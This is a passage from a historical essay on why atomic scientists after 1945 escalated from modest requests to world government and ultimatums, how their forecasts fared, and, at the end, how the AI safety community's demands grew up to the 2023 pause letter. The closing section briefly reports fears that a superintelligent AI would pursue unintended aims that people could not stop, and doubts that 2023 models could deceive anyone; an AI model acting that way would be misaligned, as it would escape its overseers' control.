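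Many on the losing side blamed secrecy, because it had kept them from arguing in public as they had over the May-Johnson Bill. The polls in Galison and Bernstein (1989), *In Any Light*, suggest that an open debate would probably have done little for the majority's unconditional refusal but might have helped Fermi and Rabi. Americans approved of Truman's decision by 73 per cent to 18, but about half also wanted to seek an agreement with Moscow first. By March that share had risen to 68 per cent, although most people expected the attempt to fail.

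It is unclear whether Moscow would have accepted. Andrei Sakharov, who did much to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, nevertheless judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. He calculated that the United States could have waited for a Soviet hydrogen test and still caught up in time. Bundy accepts the calculation but thinks no president who waited could have survived politically.

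### Smaller requests

In early February twelve physicists, including Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, publicly answered Truman without asking him to reverse his decision. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The H-Bomb Crisis* (1950), they wanted a solemn declaration that the United States would never use the hydrogen bomb first. They called the bomb "a means of extermination of whole populations" and thought that only the need to prevent its use could justify developing it. That was an argument for deterrence, which most of the movement had distrusted in 1945.

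The Federation asked for a new commission on atomic policy. It was now willing to consider control without international ownership of the plants, and to treat the veto as a minor point. Truman told reporters on 9 February that the Baruch Plan was as good as when it was drawn up and that he saw no need for a new approach. Three days later, Einstein again called on television for an authority above the nations. Urey, who had also campaigned for world government, publicly supported building the bomb.

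In the radio discussion *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), Bethe said he was in a hurry because the military had built most of its plans around the atomic bomb, so hardly anyone could now remove it. He wanted to prevent the same thing from happening with the hydrogen bomb. But on 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations for producing hydrogen bombs, before anyone knew how to make one. Galison and Bernstein attribute the order partly to Klaus Fuchs's confession of spying.

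The scientists' advice therefore changed nothing in 1950. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. The chairman of the hearing board set that charge aside, but wrote that an adviser on such matters should have a "genuine conviction" that the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces.

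### From the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to Pugwash

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini with the force of 15 million tons of TNT. Its radioactive dust fell on a Japanese fishing boat well outside the danger zone, and one of the crew died. The atomic scientists had mostly described what a bomb would do to the city it hit, but fallout could harm people far from any war.

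Russell responded with a BBC broadcast that December, then wrote a statement for eminent scientists to sign. Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) repeats much of the argument for world government. Its eleven signatories warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They argued that a ban would collapse as soon as war broke out, because both sides would start making the weapons again. People therefore had to give up war itself, which would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty".

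The resolution at the end was much milder. It urged governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* notes that this request fell short of the goal of abolishing war. Russell needed signatures from both sides of the Cold War, and he would have lost some of them by demanding any particular authority. Soviet and Chinese scientists refused to sign even this text, though the French communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie signed it with reservations. A few years earlier, Russell had been ready to threaten Moscow with war.

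The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in History News Network's *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb* that the Manifesto was influential. He reports that the press came to treat it favourably, and that it inspired campaigners in many countries. Thirty years later Mikhail Gorbachev called for "new thinking" about nuclear weapons, and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, credited the Manifesto with offering politicians a key to the age's hardest problems. Such tributes are evidence that Soviet reformers knew and liked the text, but weaker evidence that it influenced them, since Gorbachev also had an economic reason to change policy. The Soviet economy could hardly bear the cost of the arms race.

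The Manifesto also called for a conference of scientists, and the first one met in July 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had a summer home. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* counts 22 participants from ten countries, including seven Americans and three Soviets. They discussed radiation, the control of nuclear weapons and the duties of scientists. The meetings became regular. They were private, and participants did not formally represent their governments, but many knew or advised people in power. Bohr had proposed something like this in 1944.

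Szilard took part, and his demands had changed more than most. By the early 1960s he accepted that both great powers would keep nuclear weapons for some time, and he wanted each to keep only enough to deter the other. He estimated that this would take a dozen Soviet missiles and perhaps 40 American ones. In October 1960 he talked with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for two hours and proposed a telephone line between the Kremlin and the White House. The two governments set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Bernstein concludes that Szilard's efforts may have contributed slightly to a thaw in the Cold War.

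### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Scientists influenced it mainly through the public. They measured radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth, and the chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Wittner argues that popular resistance pushed a reluctant President Eisenhower into a test moratorium in 1958 and later made Kennedy draw back from testing in the atmosphere. Kennedy used Norman Cousins, the editor who in 1945 had declared national sovereignty obsolete, as his emissary to Khrushchev.

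There is less evidence for the influence of the private channel. British Pugwash (2025) credits a 1962 meeting of American and Soviet scientists with developing the idea of "black boxes", sealed instruments that would record earth tremors to help detect secret tests. The idea entered the official negotiations, but the boxes were for detecting underground explosions, which the treaty left out because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Each side relied on its own instruments to detect tests in the air, much as Fermi and Rabi had suggested for the hydrogen bomb.

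The American and Soviet governments had their own reasons to sign the treaty. They had frightened each other over Cuba in October 1962 and had just finished large series of tests. A ban on testing in the air would hinder newcomers such as China, while the two great powers could continue underground. Each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Public alarm over fallout probably made governments want to end the tests that caused it, but they went no further because of state interest. Szilard thought the celebrations were misplaced and felt defeated by them.

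### The treaties of 1968 and 1972

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection of their nuclear materials. In return they got a promise of help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

The evidence that Pugwash brought about the Non-Proliferation Treaty comes mostly from Pugwash itself. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet participant, listed the treaty among the agreements that had resulted from the scientists' proposals, according to slides held by the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP). But the United States and the Soviet Union had obvious reasons of their own to want it. China had tested a bomb in 1964, Moscow greatly feared a West German one, and Washington did not want its allies to decide for themselves when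 to start a nuclear war. Unlike the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the treaty exempted the nuclear powers' own plants from international control.

The scientists' best claim to an achievement is in limiting missile defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only two small defensive sites each. The treaty rested on the counterintuitive argument that missile defences can make a country less safe, because its rival will respond by building more missiles and may fear that the defender is preparing to strike first and then stop the weakened reply. American scientists put this argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash meetings from 1964. The Soviet scientists at first rejected it, as did their government. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still telling President Johnson that defending people was moral. Within a few years Soviet negotiators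 were proposing strict limits.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999) the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces how Soviet participants, including Millionshchikov, took the American argument home. In his account the Soviet government was hard for outsiders to influence, but a few men decided everything, so an adviser who reached them could change policy quickly. Evangelista identifies both a channel of influence and a change of mind that followed the contact, which the evidence on the other two treaties does not. But Soviet leaders also had other reasons to accept limits. Their missile defence around Moscow worked poorly, and in 1969 the American Senate approved a rival system that they had good reason to fear. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* accepts that the talks made Soviet negotiators more willing to propose extensive limits, but doubts that the treaty depended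 on them.

More research may not settle what the atomic scientists achieved. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, points to the private nature of the Pugwash meetings and the organisation's complicated structure. *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms* finds that Pugwash's leaders wrote an official history that suited their own ideals.

### What they did not prevent

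Nobody at the start of the arms race predicted what Krepon calls "five-digit" arsenals. The table's figures are rounded. The American ones are declassified US government counts, and the Soviet ones are estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

| Year | Event | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | First Soviet test | 170 | 1 |
| 1955 | Russell-Einstein Manifesto | 2,400 | 200 |
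| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 28,100 | 4,200 |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 26,500 | 14,500 |
| 1986 | Soviet arsenal at its largest | 23,300 | 40,200 |

The American arsenal grew more than a hundredfold between the hydrogen bomb debate and the test ban, and peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967. The missile agreements of 1972 limited defences and launchers, but each launcher could carry several warheads, and the combined American and Soviet total kept rising for more than a decade. It fell sharply only as the Cold War ended. The world now has about 12,000 warheads, including retired ones.

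Fewer countries have the bomb than people once expected. Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s, whereas nine have it today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and American promises to defend allies that did without their own bombs are probably part of the reason.

### Why has nobody used the bomb since 1945?

The scientists most feared a nuclear war, and none has happened. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence cannot fully explain this, because nuclear powers have also refrained from using the weapons against enemies that could not retaliate with their own. She credits a norm against nuclear use, which anti-nuclear campaigners, non-nuclear states and the United Nations helped to build. Krepon dates the start of the norm to Truman's restraint in Korea. Truman said the bomb "should not be used on innocent men, women and children".

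Korea is a fair test, because the Soviet Union still had very few bombs. But the Americans also had few suitable targets there, wanted to save their bombs for a war in Europe, and had to consider their alarmed allies. The norm was still weak in 1955, when Eisenhower said in public that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet". American leaders felt it much more strongly during the Vietnam War, by which time the campaigns against testing had made nuclear weapons seem unlike any others. Scientists helped bring about that change, as did the survivors of Hiroshima and the governments of countries without the bomb.

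Sceptics credit the bomb itself with keeping the peace. The political theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make war between the states that have them so obviously ruinous that even mediocre leaders avoid it, much as Brodie had predicted in 1946. Bone's *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* quotes a private paper from those years in which Russell conceded that the world owed its peace to nuclear weapons on both sides. The political scientist John Mueller thinks even deterrence gets too much credit, because leaders who remembered the Second World War did not want another.

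These explanations are partly compatible. Deterrence is the most convincing account of why Washington and Moscow never fought each other directly. It does little to explain why they signed particular treaties or spared weaker enemies, and the movement's influence is easier to see there. Wittner himself claims only a "braking action" for the movement's early years. Of the three main scholars who defend the movement's importance, he relies most on public pressure, Evangelista on access to leaders and Tannenwald on slow changes in what was morally acceptable for leaders to do. Von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, combines the first two. He observes that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. The hydrogen bomb decision fits this pattern well, since Oppenheimer's committee lost despite its excellent access, at a time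 when the public knew almost nothing about the issue.

### Did the drastic demands help the modest ones?

There is one good piece of evidence that the atomic scientists hindered arms control. In the autumn of 1949 Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any arms control plan less binding than the official American one would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. The official plan, the Baruch Plan, had developed from Oppenheimer's own. Because the government had asked for so much in 1946, anything smaller now looked like weakness, and Truman used the old plan as a reason not to consider a new one. For over a decade American officials kept insisting that any test ban include foreign inspectors.

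But the scientists were more willing to compromise than the officials, as the Federation's proposals of February 1950 show. A more flexible American government would still have had to deal with Stalin, who lived until 1953. The ambitious plan may have delayed an agreement by a few years, or only removed a small chance of one.

The main evidence that the early campaigns prepared the later ones is the people and institutions they shared. The *Bulletin* and the Federation survived, and Rabinowitch, Szilard, Cousins and Bethe were active in both periods. They brought experience of dealing with politicians and reporters, most of it from the fight over the domestic law and the work on international control. Some supporters of world government later worked for the treaties, but the idea itself contributed little to them, and none of the treaties included anything like the Manifesto's call to abolish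 war.

The scientists also needed conditions that had not existed in the 1940s. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy much of the other, fallout had given ordinary people a reason to object to peacetime tests, and better instruments let governments check some promises from a distance. The treaties of 1963 and 1972 did not require either country to admit inspectors. The two countries first agreed to regular inspections of each other's missile sites in a treaty of December 1987, more than forty years after the talks on the Baruch Plan began.

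## Why did careful people reach such drastic conclusions, and which premises failed?

In November 1946 the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists announced that the only solution to the bomb was international control and, in the end, the elimination of war. Governments have achieved neither, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Einstein wanted a world government, Russell an ultimatum and von Neumann a war, but their premises were similar enough to test together.

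### The reasoning they shared

People who made drastic demands believed that an atomic war would be so destructive that preventing one justified almost any sacrifice. They thought time was short, because the American monopoly would end within a few years. They expected sovereign powers to fight each other sooner or later, and they doubted that treaties, defences or the fear of retaliation would stop them.

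Most of us resist an extreme measure because its drawbacks are too great, because we might learn more by waiting, or because we hope that the danger will pass or something milder will be enough. Someone who accepts all the premises behind a drastic demand can no longer raise these objections, so a careful person could reach a drastic conclusion just by trusting the premises.

Three of the committee's other five statements, which Princeton Alumni Weekly printed, concerned technology and have held up well. The committee said that bombs would become cheap, numerous and more destructive, that no military defence was to be expected, and that other nations could rediscover the secret processes. It also said that preparing for atomic war was futile and would ruin the social order, and that if war broke out, atomic bombs would "surely destroy our civilization". The United States has prepared for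 atomic war ever since, at great expense, and its social order has survived. Nuclear powers have fought many wars without using the bomb. If the committee meant only wars between great powers, its prediction remains untested.

### Forecasting the Soviet bomb

The belief that time was short is the easiest premise to check, because people gave dates. Most of the forecasts in the table come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, gave his forecast to reporters a few days after Nagasaki, according to the newspaper article *Knowledge of Bomb Can Be Acquired in Five Years*. It applied to any country with reasonable industry and the right materials.

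| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | Three or four years | 1948–49 |
| Chadwick | August 1945 | Within five years | 1950 or earlier |
| Groves | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the work was secret | 1960–65 |
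| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | None given |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | At least four years, perhaps not before 1970 | 1952 or later |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |
| *Actual test* | | | *August 1949* |

Franck's committee came closest to predicting when the Soviet Union would have the bomb. The other scientists who named a date in 1945 or 1946 were within about two years, while Groves's longest estimate was off by more than a decade. But scientists as a group did not stay this accurate. By 1948 Compton and Oppenheimer, who knew more secrets than most of their colleagues, expected a long American monopoly. Oppenheimer later admitted that "this was a bad guess".

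Gordin notices that people with more secret information tended to predict later dates for a Soviet bomb. Groves knew that the Americans and their allies had cornered 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and this did slow the Soviet project considerably. He had also listened to the industrialists who built the American plants. According to the defence magazine War on the Rocks, one of them thought the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build a plant like the one at Oak Ridge, and Groves grew more confident with each such opinion. In June 1948 he wrote that the Soviet Union could not have made a bomb in less than a decade even if the United States had sent it the complete blueprints in 1945. Soviet spies had obtained much of the American design work. Groves knew more about this spying than any other forecaster, but he seems to have left it out of his estimate.

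The physicists were also lucky. They thought the physics was the main difficulty, while Groves thought it was industry, and Gordin finds that the obstacles Groves named delayed the Soviet project most. Neither side had allowed for Stalin, who could force a ruined country to build the plants while its people endured shortages. Gordin also points out that forecasters said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1948. Some meant a working reactor and others a tested bomb or a stockpile, so their agreement on the number was less informative to officials than it seemed.

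Still, the scientists were right and Groves was wrong on the question that mattered for policy. But many of the scientists were wrong to think that the chance of agreement would disappear along with the monopoly. Every treaty limiting nuclear weapons dates from after 1949. The Soviet test ended the possibility of a one-sided atomic war but left negotiation possible.

### Was atomic war certain?

Einstein declared in January 1946 that while sovereign states kept their own armaments, preventing war was "a virtual impossibility" (quoted in Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*), but he gave no date. The English novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official, gave dates in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* in 1960. He told scientists that the world had to choose between restricting nuclear weapons, starting with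 an agreement to stop tests, and an accelerating arms race. He said that an agreement carried some risk, but that without one, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years, and some bombs would go off within "at the most, ten years". He called this a certainty and thought that no sane man would hesitate between a risk and a certainty.

Strictly speaking, nobody can check Snow's forecast, because it assumed that governments would not reach an agreement on nuclear tests, and they signed one in 1963. But that treaty let the great powers go on testing underground, their arsenals kept growing, and China exploded a bomb in 1964. Most of what he expected to lead to disaster did happen, yet nobody used a bomb in war between his forecast and 1970.

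Snow's mistake is instructive because he gave his reasons clearly. Scientists knew how easily a state could make plutonium, he wrote, and they knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. The physicists knew about plutonium from experience, but the statistical claim also depended on the yearly chance of an explosion, which no physicist had measured. For a 95 per cent chance of an explosion within ten years, the yearly chance would have to be about 26 per cent.

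Small yearly risks add up to near certainty only if they also do not fall over time, as Scouras notes in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019). If the risk started at 2 per cent a year and halved every decade, for example, the chance that war would ever happen would be only about one in three. Whether war was certain in the long run therefore depended on whether governments could keep reducing the risk.

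Russell overlooked mutual deterrence as late as 1959. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* he compared the great powers to two drivers who race towards each other to see who swerves first. He thought they might survive a few games, but sooner or later neither would swerve. Lackey admires the comparison but considers the omission of mutual deterrence the book's greatest weakness. The first missile submarines were under construction in 1959. By the late 1960s both sides had forces that could survive an attack and strike back, so neither could gain much by striking first, and some of the most dangerous features of the contest disappeared.

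### Why survival is weak evidence

The absence of nuclear war does not show that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each of the 77 years since the first Soviet test, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one. At 0.1 per cent a year, that chance rises to 93 per cent, so a tenfold reduction in the yearly risk makes the record only twice as likely. The record is strong evidence against much higher risks. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war would have been about 2 per cent, and at Snow's 26 per cent it would have been about one in ten billion.

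Research on wars in general supports the same conclusion. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) compared the wars of 1823 to 2003 with simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed. Most of the simulations contained a peaceful stretch at least as long as the one after 1940. Under that model, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any given century is about 43 per cent. Zaidi and Dafoe give a similar warning about the atomic monopoly, pointing out that history happened only once and that a single large shock could have changed the outcome.

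Some philosophers think we can learn even less from survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that people cannot infer that planet-destroying events are rare from the fact that the earth still exists, because nobody lives on the planets that such events destroyed. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the absence of past disasters should still lower our estimate of their rate, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we could hardly have had different evidence. The problem hardly arises for nuclear war, because Scouras finds no credible way for it to kill everyone, so there would have been survivors to record it.

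Near misses are a better reason for caution. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) describes incidents from 1962 to 2002. In November 1979 somebody mistakenly fed test data simulating a Soviet attack into an American warning system, and officers had to check another radar network to learn that the alarm was false. In September 1983 Soviet equipment reported five approaching American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would use far more than five, so he reported the alarm as false. In 1995 Russian radar mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a submarine's missile, and President Yeltsin deliberated over the phone for several minutes until it was clear where the rocket was heading.

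The check in 1979 worked as its designers intended, but in other cases avoiding disaster depended on one person's judgement. In November 1962, for example, a British intelligence officer in Moscow received a prearranged signal that a Soviet attack was imminent. He guessed that the Soviet authorities had caught his agent and learned the code, and he disobeyed his orders to pass the warning on. The research institute Chatham House studied such incidents and concluded that people had several times saved the situation, often by disobeying instructions, and that deterrence was not the only plausible explanation for the absence of nuclear war.

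It is hard to say how close any of these incidents came to war. The most famous concerns a Soviet submarine near Cuba in October 1962, whose captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, calls it perhaps the most serious incident of the Cold War and notes that it became public only in 2002. But the historian Sergey Radchenko, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, objects that the story rests on contradictory memories, and he finds it sensible to think the chance of war was tiny. The men who managed the crisis also disagreed. Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put it at most at one in a hundred. Hellman (2022) quotes another adviser, Douglas Dillon, as seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

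Estimates of the present danger also vary. The engineer Martin Hellman thinks the risk that deterrence will fail is on the order of 1 per cent a year. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) found that the median expert put the chance of nuclear weapons killing at least ten million people by 2045 at 5 per cent, or about a quarter of one per cent a year. Both figures are far too low to justify Snow's certainty, but high enough to make his worry reasonable.

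### Were ordinary measures useless?

The people who made drastic demands underestimated how well ordinary measures would work. Mutual deterrence, which Brodie had described in 1946, did much of what they thought only a world authority could do, and treaties, telephone links and better warning systems helped. The record is not proof that these measures will always be enough.

They worked partly because nuclear weapons are hard to make, which had nothing to do with policy. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which scientists find an easy way to make them. Deterrence can restrain a few governments that have a great deal to lose, but it would hardly restrain thousands of small groups, so Einstein's case would have been much stronger in that world. The scientists of 1945 correctly expected the cost of a bomb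 to fall, but a bomb programme still needs a supply of uranium and large plants.

### An ultimatum as a sum

The belief that the stakes were unlimited did the most to make extreme measures look reasonable. Scouras describes a series of theories of how nuclear weapons might kill everyone, starting with a wartime worry that a bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. People later feared worldwide fallout, then the loss of the ozone layer, and now a "nuclear winter" in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight. He thinks a large war might kill billions, but not everyone. In 1948 the United States had at most fifty bombs, too few even to end civilisation.

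Writing out the argument for an ultimatum shows how much this matters. Behind Russell's proposals, Lackey finds the utilitarian argument that a small one-sided war now is a lesser evil than a much larger two-sided war later. Let *a* be the chance that the other side accepts the ultimatum, *D1* the number of deaths in a war now, *D2* the number in a later war, and *p* the chance of that later war without an ultimatum. Assume for the moment that either acceptance or victory removes the danger for good.

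- The ultimatum leads to war only if the other side refuses, so it costs (1 − *a*) × *D1* deaths on average.
- Waiting costs *p* × *D2* deaths on average.
- The ultimatum therefore costs fewer deaths if *p* is greater than (1 − *a*) × *D1* / *D2*.

The table gives this threshold for a later war that kills 500 million people. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of acceptance | War now kills 20 million | War now kills 200 million |
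|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 20% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 36% |

Someone who puts the chance of a later war at 10 per cent should favour the ultimatum if a war now would kill 20 million people, and oppose it if the war would kill 200 million. So Russell could support the ultimatum without thinking that atomic war was certain, as long as he thought that a war in 1948 would be short. A short war was very unlikely, because there were so few bombs and the bombers were so unreliable.

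Unlimited stakes are also a problem for this sum. As *D2* grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero, until the slightest chance of a worse war later seems to justify any war now. A Soviet planner who expected an American attack could have used the same sum to justify attacking first.

It leaves out the possibility that a defeated country could restart its bomb programme, or that a government that had signed under threat could cheat. If the ultimatum removed only half of the later danger, every threshold in the table would double. The United States would also have had to repeat the threat whenever another country came close to a bomb, including friends such as Britain and France. If each of five later ultimatums carried a 10 per cent chance of war, the chance of at least one war would be 41 per cent. Lackey also suspects that the first ultimatum might have prompted the Soviet army to occupy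 Western Europe before any bomb fell.

The sum leaves out law and rights. International law forbids attacking a country for what it might do later, and most of the dead would have been people with no say in Soviet policy. On many moral views, a government may not kill them to reduce a future risk, even when the total is favourable. Scouras rejects multiplying likelihood by consequences for nuclear war, since a rare catastrophe and a frequent smaller one may need quite different policies even when the product is the same. Most important, the sum compares an ultimatum only with waiting, but governments that waited could also build up deterrence, negotiate and see whether Soviet leaders changed, and each of these lowered *p*.

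### Guilt, fame, company and frustration

These errors were not obvious in 1946, but others at the time, including Brodie, avoided some of them. Perhaps the advocates' situation made them more willing to accept the weak premises.

Guilt, the usual suggestion, may explain why scientists campaigned at all, but it does less to explain what they asked for. Einstein said that the Emergency Committee's work came from the "heavy responsibility" physicists had taken on by creating the bomb. A 1954 essay in The Spectator describes a "professional horror" among scientists, because the first use of applied science's greatest triumph had been the largest slaughter of any day in history. If guilt had shaped their demands, the most drastic ones should have come from Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, but Chicago and Oak Ridge led the movement. Oppenheimer, who spoke of blood on his hands,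 was more cautious than most of the campaigners, while Russell and Cousins made drastic demands despite having had no part in the bomb.

Sudden fame probably mattered more. Within weeks of Hiroshima, young physicists were teaching senators, and people asked them about world politics as well as physics. Their recent experience had also taught them to ignore practical men. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the President's chief military adviser, had said "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off. Having been right about the bomb, the scientists might well have thought that the diplomats' doubts were worth no more than Leahy's. Snow wrote in the same spirit in 1960, claiming that scientists knew the danger more directly than any politician could.

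They also spent much of their time with people who agreed with them. Psychologists have found that discussion tends to push like-minded groups further in the direction they already lean, and the laboratory associations were groups of this kind. But so were Groves and his industrialists, who reassured one another that the Soviet Union was at least ten years from a bomb. Spending time with like-minded people also didn't produce agreement on remedies, as Einstein's quarrel with Russell shows.

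The failure of milder requests is the most natural explanation, but it fits only some of these people. Urey moved from international control towards a federation without the Soviet Union as the United Nations talks broke down. Einstein, Cousins and Russell, however, made drastic proposals in the autumn of 1945, before the talks had begun. After the Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly, which had made haste seem necessary, failure had the opposite effect and the scientists began to ask for less. In a newsletter that followed the test, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) printed a tentative statement that the two powers were no closer to agreement than two and a half years earlier, that talks "seeking a perfect solution" offered little hope, and that the United States needed a new approach.

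### Biologists and climate scientists

In the 1970s molecular biologists faced a danger created by their own research and did not escalate their demands. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. The following February about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment, and that a few experiments should wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, issued similar rules. It relaxed them within a few years, as the work turned out to be much safer than feared.

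The biologists were as eminent and close-knit as the physicists, and they also felt responsible for what they had made. But they asked for a pause in their own work. A few hundred laboratories could grant this, one funding agency could enforce much of it, and a laboratory that cheated would gain little. Their first request succeeded, so they had no reason to make a larger one.

The Asilomar organisers also chose a smaller problem by leaving biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union sent scientists to the meeting while it was building a secret biological weapons programme, which went on to use the new methods. Asilomar achieved nothing on biological weapons, a problem much more like the one the atomic scientists faced.

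Climate scientists have waited longer for governments to act. James Hansen, who directed a NASA research institute, told the US Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun. The United Nations' climate panel has published regular assessments since 1990, while yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half. Most climate scientists still rely on reports and advice, but some have turned to direct action. Police arrested Hansen at a protest against coal mining in West Virginia in 2009. In April 2022 Peter Kalmus, a NASA climate scientist, chained himself to the entrance of a bank building in Los Angeles. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose scientists had once campaigned for world government, dismissed the earth scientist Rose Abramoff in January 2023 after she and Kalmus held up a protest banner at a scientific conference.

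These protesters want a rapid end to fossil fuels, which is a drastic demand because every economy uses them. Their frustration resembles that of the atomic scientists, and it has made them willing to break the law and accept the punishment, but it has not led them to ask one great power to threaten another with war. The short American monopoly on the atomic bomb gave some people in the 1940s a reason to consider force that climate scientists have never had. No country has a brief monopoly that it could use to impose a climate policy on the rest, and because the damage builds up gradually, action is still worth taking after any particular date has passed.

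## What does the AI safety community demand, and how did its demands grow?

The AI safety community, the researchers and advocates whose main concern is a catastrophe from advanced AI, also began with modest requests. For about twenty years its members did technical research and advised the companies building AI. Since 2023 some have asked governments for a worldwide halt, and one of the community's founders has written that states should be willing to bomb a data centre to enforce it. Many others reject a halt and want outside checks, more openness or slower progress.

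### Research and advice

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, helped found the organisation that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At first he wanted to speed up the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Within a few years he came to think that such a machine would probably pursue aims nobody had intended, and that people would be unable to stop it. MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims match what people want.

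Other researchers worked on more practical versions of the problem. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and several colleagues described faults that existing methods might produce, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, held a conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The institute published principles for AI developers, including that they should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

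None of this required anything of states, except perhaps money for research. It relied on AI developers to be careful, and some people who worried about AI decided to build it themselves. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company attracts good staff and customers, and its rivals copy its practices to keep up. He admits that a careful company in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

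### Ten weeks in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that companies and independent experts use the pause to agree on safety rules that outsiders would audit, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm.

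The request was narrower than its critics supposed. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to stop AI research in general or have existing products withdrawn. Only a few companies could train such large models. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people signed within a year, but the companies went on training. Elon Musk, who signed, announced his own AI company a few months later.

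Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra months. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

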